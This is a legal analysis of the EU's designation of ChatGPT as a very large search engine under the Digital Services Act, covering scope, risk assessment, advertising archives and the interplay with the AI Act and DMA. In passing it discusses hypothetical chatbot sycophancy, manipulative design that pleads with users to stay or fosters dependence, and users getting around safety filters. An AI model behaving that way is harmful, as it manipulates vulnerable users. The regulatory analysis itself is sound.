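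For OpenAI's liability, the reasoning in the unpublished decision could matter more than the label. To designate ChatGPT, the Commission had to treat it as an intermediary service. If it did so because ChatGPT retrieves web pages or stores prompts, the decision gives OpenAI little help in avoiding liability for the text that the model writes. If the decision describes the answers themselves as information provided by others, OpenAI could cite it in national courts even though ChatGPT is classed as a search engine, and would have much of the advantage that The Next Web thought the Commission had withheld.

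## Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the user figure behind the decision includes only people who use ChatGPT search. Marco Bassini pointed out in Il Sole 24 Ore that only some of the chatbot's features work like a search engine. This leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to those features or to the whole service. If it applies the DSA only to the search features, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT handles web results but not, for example, how it talks to a lonely teenager.

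As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have clarified which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI has hinted at its own view. After the decision, a spokesperson said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, but did not mention the rest of ChatGPT. A press statement is not a legal position, but the wording matches the restriction OpenAI attaches to its user figures.

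### What the Commission means by "hybrid service"

"Hybrid service" is not a legal category. The Commission uses the term for a product that combines a function covered by one of the DSA's categories with other functions that the category does not cover. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), its review of the designation rules, applied the term to the online shop Shein. In January 2026 the European Commission used it for WhatsApp, and in August for ChatGPT. Zalando and Snapchat are similarly mixed:

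| Service | Function that fits the category | Other function |
|---|---|---|
| Shein | Marketplace for other sellers | Selling its own goods |
| Zalando | Partner programme | Selling its own goods |
| Snapchat | Social network | Private messaging |
| WhatsApp | Channels | Private messaging |
| ChatGPT | Searching the web | Answering without a search |

In the 2025 review, the Commission gave two examples of why a function might fall outside the categories. It may be a private communication service, like WhatsApp's messaging, or it may not involve third-party content, as when Zalando sells its own stock. An answer that ChatGPT writes from its training is more like Zalando's stock, because OpenAI's own model produces it.

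The Commission also said that platforms and search engines were becoming "more and more intertwined". It concluded that the scope of designations had to be "sufficiently broad" to reflect changes in technology and the market. This suggests that the Commission would resist a very narrow reading of its ChatGPT decision. But it was describing general policy nine months before that decision, and it did not explain how a broad designation should treat functions that fall outside the law's categories.

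### The Snapchat and WhatsApp precedents

The Commission announced the designation of "WhatsApp", not "WhatsApp Channels", but said in the same notice that private messaging remained outside the platform definition. The fact that it named "ChatGPT" without qualification in the August decision therefore does not prove that it meant to cover everything ChatGPT does.

According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission earlier designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They mention this to show that the ChatGPT decision, which does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions, is consistent with past practice. The example seems to show the opposite, since the Commission evidently did distinguish between Snapchat's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine may mean only that the Commission designates a product under its ordinary name, even if just one part of it meets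 the definition.

Neither precedent fits ChatGPT well. The DSA's recitals expressly exclude private messages from dissemination to the public, but the law has no such exclusion for chatbot conversations. WhatsApp's functions are also easier to tell apart, because channel posts and private messages appear in different places and have different audiences. ChatGPT answers in the same window whether or not it searches, and the model often determines whether to search.

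The Commission also worded its two announcements differently. It wrote that Channels, a single feature, met the definition of a platform. But in its press release of 31 August, it wrote that ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" qualifies as a search engine, and it listed no excluded functions. This favours a broader reading of the ChatGPT designation only slightly, because the Commission may have left out the details when it reduced its reasoning to two sentences.

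### Search answers only

Politico's Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck give the narrowest account of what the designation covers. According to their report, as relayed by The Next Web, the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though it could contain misinformation.

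This account fits the definition of a search engine, which depends on searching the web. It also fits recital 119 of the AI Act, where the legislators applied the label to chatbots only "to the extent that" they search. Two days after the decision, Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg called the classification defensible and described chatbots as a kind of search engine insofar as they search the web and use what they find in their answers (*Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, 2026).

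The *Zalando* judgment supports the same reading. Zalando's shop counted as a platform only because of its partner programme, so by analogy ChatGPT would count as a search engine only because of its search function.

It is much harder to say where a search answer ends. Suppose ChatGPT looks up the candidates in a local election, and the user then asks which would do most for cyclists. ChatGPT could answer from the pages it has already found, without a new search. If that answer counts as a search result, the designation extends well into the conversation. Otherwise, two consecutive answers based on the same pages fall under different rules.

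The search-only approach would also leave out errors ChatGPT makes when it answers from memory. A list of candidates written from memory is more likely to be out of date than one based on a fresh search, but OpenAI would not have to consider the error because no search took place, even though the decision not to search may have caused the error. Answers from memory are probably not rare across all topics, given how seldom ChatGPT searched for informational prompts in cloro's test, though a question about current candidates is more likely than most to trigger a search.

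OpenAI could reduce its obligations by making ChatGPT search less often. It would have commercial reasons not to, but rewarding a company for having its chatbot check fewer sources would be a strange result for a law concerned with misinformation.

### The whole product

Before the decision, Joris van Hoboken, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who co-wrote the analysis of active recipients, thought the Commission could limit the designation to the search function and class it as a search engine. Or it could cover all the model's capabilities and class ChatGPT as a platform or service, which would make compliance much more demanding. PYMNTS's *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025) relayed his view from Politico.

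Van Hoboken's options linked the scope of the designation to the label. If that link is correct, the Commission accepted a narrow scope when it chose the search engine label. But it could also have applied that label to the entire product. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) described the decision roughly that way, as a finding that a chatbot which pulls live results from the internet functions as a search engine.

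Covering all of ChatGPT would be easiest to administer, because OpenAI would not need to establish whether each answer involved a search. Users would also have the same protection throughout a conversation. This approach would match the Commission's stated preference for designations broad enough to keep up with new features.

The legal basis is weak, however. Article 33 allows the Commission to designate only platforms and search engines, not whatever else a company offers in the same app. The Commission would need to explain why a conversation without a search is still part of a search engine.

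The Commission could argue that ChatGPT's functions are too closely connected to separate. It succeeded with a similar argument about Zalando's visitors, but OpenAI, unlike Zalando, already counts the relevant users separately. If the unpublished decision covers every conversation, that breadth is probably what OpenAI would have the best chance of overturning in court.

### Search and the systems that shape it

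Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to cover more than search without treating every conversation as a search. Article 34(1) requires the provider of a very large search engine to assess the risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems", including algorithmic systems, and from the way people use the service. They argue that there is a case for counting ChatGPT's chat function as a related system in its own right. ChatGPT search would then be the designated service, but OpenAI would have to include the chat function in its risk assessment.

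The Commission also mentioned "related systems" in its press release, but it used the phrase for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox together, so the phrase is not evidence that it had the chat function in mind.

The DSA does not define "related system". A sensible test would be whether the system affects what the designated service shows its users. OpenAI's model passes because it often decides whether to search, writes the queries and composes the answer. ChatGPT's memory also passes, because something a user mentions in a private conversation can change the results of a later search.

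ChatGPT search is now part of a designated service. By the reasoning in the Commission's October 2025 statement on AI models inside such services, which Stieffatre also reported, OpenAI's model should therefore fall under the DSA, at least for its role in search.

It is less certain that the chat function as a whole is a related system. Almost everything in ChatGPT uses the same model, so a loose test would cover the entire product and make the definition of a search engine almost irrelevant to the scope of the risk assessment. A better test is whether a particular characteristic of the model affects search. For instance, a tendency to agree with users could distort a summary of web pages as well as encourage someone's delusions. OpenAI would have to assess that tendency because of its effect on search, even if some of the harm occurs elsewhere. A feature that only encouraged people to continue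 personal conversations would be much harder to include.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that, even if the chat function is not a related system, Article 34 would still allow scrutiny of how OpenAI designs and uses its model, from the training data to the ranking of output, because these choices affect the information people receive. They cite recital 84, which identifies the way algorithms amplify and select information as a source of systemic risk. The recital is good support for examining how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, but it has little to do with companionship.

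This interpretation has the best legal support. It fits the definition of a search engine, gives effect to the words "related systems", and explains why OpenAI could count only search users. Mast's comments are consistent with it. He noted that systemic risks can come from both the design and the operation of a service, and he wanted regulators to look at how people in the EU use ChatGPT as well as at laboratory tests.

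### The election questions and the emotional conversation

The differences are easiest to see in specific conversations:

| Exchange | Search answers only | Search and related systems | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches for the candidates in a local election and names them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT advises a user whom to vote for, without a search | Not covered | Probably covered through the model | Covered |
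| A user has a long emotional conversation, without a search | Not covered | Uncertain | Covered |

For the list of candidates, OpenAI would have to consider risks such as ChatGPT leaving out a minor candidate or relying on an outdated page. Such a mistake could be a systemic risk if ChatGPT repeated it to many voters, though a single wrong answer is not.

The Politico example separates naming candidates from discussing how to vote, but Article 3(j) does not distinguish between facts and advice. On the narrowest reading, whether an answer is covered depends on whether ChatGPT searched to produce it, however political the question. If ChatGPT looks up the parties' manifestos and recommends one, the recommendation is covered as part of the search answer, while a list of candidates from memory is not covered.

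Even when ChatGPT gives voting advice without a search, the related-systems approach would probably require OpenAI to assess the model for political bias, because a model that favours one party in conversation may also favour it when selecting and summarising news articles. The duty would apply to the model's general behaviour, so it would not make OpenAI responsible under Article 34 for every piece of advice.

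Emotional conversations are the hardest use of ChatGPT to classify. Vermeulen and Lemoine include minors and mental well-being among the risks for which scrutiny of the model will matter most, but they do not explain how a search engine would cause harm in a conversation that involves no search. The European Commission also listed both risks when it announced the designations, but the list applied to all three services, and both risks are obvious concerns for Reddit and Roblox.

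Bassini thinks the designation will let the Commission require OpenAI to build protections for users' physical and mental well-being into the application, possibly including emergency mechanisms for cases of immediate risk. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*, citing the German broadcaster DW, similarly suggests that OpenAI's risk assessment may need to cover mental health interactions. Both are predictions about how the Commission will use its powers, and Bassini leaves open whether those powers apply to all of ChatGPT.

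A legal duty that covers only ChatGPT's search function could in practice improve other conversations too. If the Commission required ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users during searches and direct them to help, OpenAI would have little reason to switch off that protection when no search was running. But the duty would not require OpenAI to study harms that develop only over weeks of conversation, such as emotional dependence.

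### The critics' case

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament and one of the DSA's main negotiators, objects that the designation misses risks in the chatbot itself. Her examples are "emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design" (Reed, 2026, *EU Designates Gpt Chat as Search Engine Under DSA*). According to The Next Web, she asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules cover these risks.

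The concern is serious. The Next Web cites a California lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine as an example of litigation over chatbots used for companionship, though a lawsuit contains allegations and cannot show how common such harm is. The article also cites a report by the insurer AXA that as many as 60% of adults worldwide use chatbots for therapy. That seems far too high for adults in general, but Schaldemose's point does not depend on it, because even a small share of ChatGPT's users would be many people.

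Her claim that these risks fall outside the strongest obligations is less clearly correct. It is true if the designation covers only search answers, but not if the chat function is a related system. Her request for clarification is therefore more persuasive than her conclusion. Until the Commission clarifies the scope, OpenAI can use the narrower interpretation in its first risk assessment and wait for the Commission to object.

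João Pedro Quintais, an associate law professor at the University of Amsterdam, also calls ChatGPT a hybrid, but he means a combination of a search engine, an online platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. The Commission doesn't mention anything like this publishing function in its press release, and neither of the DSA's two categories for very large services was written for it.

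If the Commission had classed ChatGPT as a platform, it would have been subject to specific articles on interface design and minors that do not apply to search engines. The Commission would still have had to decide whether those articles covered private conversations.

If the gap lies in the DSA's categories, the EU's legislators may have to close it. The Commission concluded in its 2025 review that the existing categories could accommodate new technology, but added that it might have to reconsider because of generative AI. Its next full evaluation of the law is due by 17 November 2027.

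Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now sees more potential in the current rules, and told Politico that the designation was an opportunity to examine ChatGPT's design decisions and treat it as a product. The Next Web notes that the Commission has already used the DSA this way against Meta, pursuing the company over addictive design aimed at children.

This approach is promising because Article 34 expressly covers risks from a service's design, and OpenAI can change a design for all users at once. The Commission also wouldn't have to judge individual conversations. But the comparison with Meta is limited, because Facebook and Instagram are designated as platforms and the features that keep people scrolling are central to how they distribute content. For ChatGPT, the Commission would first have to connect the design feature to search. That would be fairly easy for a model that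 is too eager to agree, but harder for one that only tells a user it missed them.

### How far the AI Act fills the gap

The AI Act applies to OpenAI regardless of how the Commission reads the DSA designation. Among other things, it requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web, enforcement began at the end of August 2026, when the Commission questioned AI companies about their security procedures.

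In principle, it makes sense for the two laws to cover different risks. Mast suggests that the AI Act could address risks in the model itself, while the DSA addresses the service as people use it. The same model may be safe enough in a programming tool but harmful in an app that remembers personal details and is available to teenagers at night. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir before the decision that classing ChatGPT as a very large search engine would extend scrutiny to more issues than the AI Act covered at the time.

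PYMNTS notes that a business does not become a very large search engine merely by building a chatbot on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's duties under the AI Act still apply to the underlying model, but the DSA's extra duties would apply to the other company's product only if that product were itself designated, with its own users counted against the threshold.

According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules to the extent that it is embedded in a designated very large platform or search engine. Authorities should then presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

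The scope of the designation therefore matters under both laws. If it covers only search answers, the presumption should extend only to the model's use in search, and OpenAI must deal with its other uses under the AI Act. If it covers the whole product, OpenAI could argue that its DSA risk assessment satisfies more of its AI Act duties. A broad designation would thus add obligations under the DSA but might relax some under the AI Act. The exception for uncovered risks should still require OpenAI to address dangers that an assessment of a search engine could easily miss, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon.

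A recital cannot by itself release OpenAI from a duty, but this one confirms that the legislators expected the DSA to apply to models inside designated services. It also adds support for treating OpenAI's model as a related system, though the words "to the extent that" again suggest a limit.

Leufer doubts that the AI Act will deal with the harms that worry Schaldemose. He told Politico that the Act's guidance is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". According to The Next Web, an expert group singled out the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation, but not emotional dependence.

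Leufer's criticism is a fair description of priorities, but the law covers more than that list. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, so The Next Web goes too far when it states flatly that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not such a risk. But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker chatbot can also make someone dependent on it, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this problem falls outside the definition.

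The AI Act could help if ChatGPT manipulated voters on a large scale, but probably not if it gave poor or slightly biased voting advice. The act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, where this distorts a person's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban applies to emotional conversations whether or not ChatGPT searches the web. But it is aimed at severe cases and does not require OpenAI to look for early signs of dependence, whereas a DSA risk assessment could.

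## Which duties depend on the label

Either label would have required OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's risks, pay for yearly audits and give researchers access to data. The platform label would have added rules that mostly protect individual users, such as one giving them the right to contest a ban. The Commission can pursue many of the same aims by requiring OpenAI to reduce systemic risks, but this route is slower and gives users no rights of their own.

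### The two labels compared

The table shows whom each article of the DSA binds, according to the official text.

| Article | Duty | Very large platforms (Reddit, Roblox) | Very large search engines (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Handle complaints about moderation decisions | Yes | No |
| 21 | Engage in out-of-court dispute settlement | Yes | No |
| 22 | Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers" | Yes | No |
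| 25 | Avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Yes | No |
| 26 | Label advertisements, explain their targeting and not target by sensitive data | Yes | No |
| 27 | Explain how recommender systems work | Yes | No |
| 28 | Protect minors and not show them advertisements based on profiling | Yes | No |
| 34, 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes | Yes |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Yes | Yes |
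| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | Yes | Yes |
| 39 | Keep a public archive of advertisements | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | Yes | Yes |

The maximum fine is also the same, at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as Search Engine Journal reports.

Articles 38 and 40(3) bind both very large platforms and very large search engines in the published law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). Article 40(3) lets regulators make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Article 38 is easy to get wrong because the version that the European Union circulated in September 2022, a few weeks before the law was final, applied both articles only to very large platforms.

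Articles 20 to 28 bind any online platform, designated or not, unless its provider is a micro or small enterprise. OpenAI must therefore follow them for its public Developer Forum if that forum is a platform.

Whether Articles 20 to 28 apply depends entirely on the label. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* attributes the Commission's scrutiny to "risk and reach, rather than business model or label", which is a fair description of Articles 34 to 40, though even these shared duties may need some adjustment. The legislators extended them to search engines only "to the extent they are applicable", as quoted in Prighter's *Recital 75*.

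### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, the European Commission's compliance deadline. The company must then repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. ChatGPT began showing advertising in Europe days before the designation, so OpenAI did not have to assess the advertising system before launch. It will have to include the system in its first assessment.

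Article 34 lists four groups of risks: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and health and minors. The first fits a chatbot least well, because it concerns the "dissemination" of illegal content. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that ChatGPT has no reposting or follower system to spread such content, but they consider the risk comparably serious because users can get around the safety filters and obtain illegal material written for their own purposes. It is a stretch to call one answer to one person dissemination. The word makes little difference, though, because instructions for a weapon would also be a risk to public security, and that group does not require dissemination.

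Vermeulen and Lemoine want the assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. They describe media pluralism as its own category of systemic risk. The official text lists it among several fundamental rights in the second category, but OpenAI must still consider it.

The yearly audit covers every duty in the DSA's third chapter that applies to the service, including any that apply to it as a hosting service. The auditor will therefore probably have to judge whether ChatGPT is a host, a question on which legal scholars disagree. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, OpenAI has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond.

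OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the regulators once it is complete, but does not have to publish it until three months after receiving the audit report. If the first audit takes the full year, publication could come as late as spring 2028. OpenAI must report sooner on content moderation, by about the start of March 2027 and then every six months. Those reports must include user numbers for each member state.

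Researchers can request data under Article 40 with or without official vetting. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that those without it can still obtain whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This access is much less useful for a chatbot than for Reddit, because most of ChatGPT's output appears in private conversations.

The more promising way is for researchers vetted by a national regulator to request non-public data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT cites each publisher. OpenAI could ask the Irish regulator to amend the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security, but it would have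 to propose another way to provide sufficient data.

### How far risk mitigation can replace the platform rules

Article 35 requires OpenAI to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. Its examples overlap with most of the platform rules. They include redesigning an interface, changing how moderation works, verifying users' ages, adding parental controls and cooperating with trusted flaggers, which are organisations that regulators recognise as expert at spotting illegal content.

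The label affects how the Commission could act against **manipulative design**. Suppose ChatGPT pleaded with users to stay when they tried to end a conversation. If ChatGPT were a platform, the Commission could act under Article 25 by showing that the interface manipulates people or impairs their ability to decide freely. With ChatGPT classed as a search engine, the Commission would instead have to show a systemic risk connected to the designated service under Articles 34 and 35. It is uncertain whether it could do so for conversations without a search. OpenAI would also choose the remedy first, and the Commission would then have to show that it was inadequate.

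Unlike Article 25, however, Article 35 has no exception for practices already covered by EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It can also address a design that is harmful without being deceptive, such as one that encourages emotional dependence. Consumer law and the GDPR apply to OpenAI whatever label ChatGPT has, so the absence of Article 25 leaves a smaller gap than the table suggests.

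The label also makes fairly little difference to the general protection of minors. Article 28 requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security, a standard about as flexible as Article 35's. The main difference is that Article 28 applies without a finding of systemic risk.

Procedures for individual complaints are much harder to replace. Suppose OpenAI's filters wrongly flag a student's questions about wartime propaganda as extremism, and the company closes her account. If ChatGPT were classed as a platform, she would have at least six months to complain free of charge, and OpenAI could not leave the decision to software alone. She could also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Its decision would not be binding, but OpenAI would have to pay the body's fees if she won.

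As a user of a search engine, she has none of these rights under the DSA. OpenAI does offer appeals, according to its DSA page, but it could change or withdraw them for ChatGPT search without breaching Article 20. A single mistaken ban is not a systemic risk, but a pattern of them might be if it affected freedom of expression. The Commission could then expect OpenAI to improve its moderation, which would help future users more than the student.

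### Reports of illegal content

Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosting services, regardless of whether they are labelled platforms or search engines. Under Article 16, a host must let people report illegal content electronically, decide on each report in a non-arbitrary way and tell the sender the outcome. Under Article 17, it must tell affected users why it removed their content or suspended their accounts. If OpenAI hosts the student's prompts, it must give her this explanation and say whether it used automated tools to reach the decision.

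OpenAI's DSA page has a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". This suggests the company accepts that it hosts some content, but the page does not identify which. It could be files in custom GPTs, saved conversations or posts on the Developer Forum. OpenAI may also have provided the form as a precaution, since a form costs little compared with a breach of the law.

The form is not an admission that ChatGPT is a platform, because a service can host content without being a platform. It is also not an admission that users supply the model's answers. OpenAI's annual *Transparency Report 2025* is just as ambiguous, because it cites Articles 15 and 24 as its legal basis, and Article 24 contains duties for both platforms and search engines.

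The only duty that platforms and search engines share in Article 24 is to publish and supply user numbers, and the legislators named the two separately each time. Lorente and Gardhouse take the shared coverage as a sign that search engines, like platforms, are hosts, which would extend Articles 16 and 17 to every search engine. If anything, the separate naming suggests that the legislators saw two different kinds of service.

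A chatbot's answer is hard to report under Article 16 in any case, because the report should give the content's exact location, such as a web address. A roofer who hears that ChatGPT called him a fraudster in a neighbour's private conversation has no address to give. The article allows other identifying information where necessary, so he could send a screenshot, but OpenAI could still argue that the answer isn't hosted content.

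If OpenAI hosts users' conversations with ChatGPT, Article 18 also requires it to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty matters for a chatbot because people may reveal such plans to it in private.

### What a recommender system is in a chatbot

Article 38 applies only to services that use recommender systems, and Marco Bassini asked in Il Sole 24 Ore when a chatbot can be said to contain one. The DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests specific information to users or determines its order or prominence, including in response to a search. The definition mentions only systems "used by an online platform", but it must also cover those used by search engines, because Article 38 expressly names search engines and would otherwise be meaningless for them.

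ChatGPT's list of sources easily fits the definition, because the system picks a few web pages from many and orders them. The written answer is harder to classify. If a user asks for a restaurant and ChatGPT names only two of the ten it found, it affects the restaurants' prominence more than a ranked list would, since the user may never learn about the other eight. But when ChatGPT writes an explanation of photosynthesis, it does not obviously recommend anything.

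Regulators could sensibly treat ChatGPT as a recommender when it selects among things it has found, such as restaurants, products or news articles. The duty would then cover much of ChatGPT search without counting every sentence as a recommendation.

OpenAI would have to offer a version of those selections that does not use profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their preferences or behaviour. If ChatGPT looks only for vegan restaurants because it remembers that the user is vegan, that is probably profiling, but if the user types "vegan restaurants", ChatGPT is following the request. An option to search without memory or past conversations would therefore probably be enough.

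Bassini warns that the duty could have significant implications for a business built on personalised answers. These effects should be limited, because Article 38 requires only that users have an option without profiling, and OpenAI could keep personalisation as the default. Still, Amazon took the duty seriously enough to ask the EU General Court, in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), to remove it if the court would not annul the company's whole designation. The court rejected Amazon's challenge.

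The search engine label also makes the option easier to hide. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several recommender options to put the choice where users see the recommendations, and to explain the main ranking criteria in their terms and conditions. It covers only platforms, so OpenAI could probably place the option in a settings menu, although Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27 and might be read as extending those requirements to search engines.

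### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that the ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads. On 31 August, the day of the designation, OpenAI began letting European advertisers buy space directly. That same day, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year at the current rate.

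Under Article 39, OpenAI must build a searchable public archive of these advertisements and keep each one there until a year after it last appeared. Each entry must show the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups it targeted or excluded, and how many people it reached. As with recommender systems, the DSA's definition of an advertisement mentions only platforms, but Article 39 explicitly covers search engines too.

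The advertisement archive will reveal less about a chatbot than about a social network if OpenAI matches advertisements to what people are discussing. An entry might show that a travel company targeted adults in Germany, but not which conversations its advertisement appeared beside. The archive could not reproduce those conversations because it must not contain users' personal data. Researchers would probably need to request data under Article 40 to find out whether lenders' advertisements reach people who have just described money troubles.

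OpenAI states that advertisements are labelled, are kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. The archive would contain only what OpenAI itself classed as advertising, so no one could use it to confirm the last claim. If a hotel paid to be named in an answer, that mention would also be an advertisement under the DSA and belong in the archive.

Several of the Act's advertising rules apply to platforms but not to search engines, the category ChatGPT was put in. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* noted one of them. Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain the targeting when the advertisement is shown. It also bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as information about health or political views. Article 28 bans advertisements based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain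 that the user is a minor.

The ban on using sensitive data to target ads is probably the most important loss, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and beliefs. According to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026), Sandro Gozi, a liberal member of the European Parliament, asked just before the designation whether existing EU rules can prevent such targeting. Article 26 clearly bans it on platforms. For ChatGPT, the main protection is the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data but allows it in some cases, such as with explicit consent.

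OpenAI's own policy is stricter. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* quotes the company's help pages, which rule out advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. OpenAI could relax that policy as its advertising business grows. The Commission could respond under Article 35, whose possible measures include changes to advertising systems, but it would first need to show a systemic risk.

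### Gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act

The search engine label may also bring OpenAI closer to regulation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the services the DMA regulates include online search engines but not generative AI. They think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though it would involve a stricter test than the one ChatGPT has passed.

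The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

- **Size:** it had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- **Reach:** the service had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 yearly business users in the last financial year.
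- **Durability:** the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

OpenAI should pass the test of size, since investors valued it at several times €75 billion in 2025. A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites it indexes, so ChatGPT search should easily have 10,000. But it can't yet pass the test of durability, because OpenAI reported only 11.2 million EU users for ChatGPT search in 2024. The first year that could count is therefore 2025, and the presumption could not apply before 2028. The Commission could act sooner after a market investigation, but it would have to show that ChatGPT search already has, or will soon have, a lasting position as a gateway between businesses and their customers.

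The strongest objection to the DSA label would not arise under the DMA, because the DMA's definition of a search engine does not require an intermediary service. OpenAI may now be able to apply for Google's search data, but as a gatekeeper it would have to offer its own to rival search engines.
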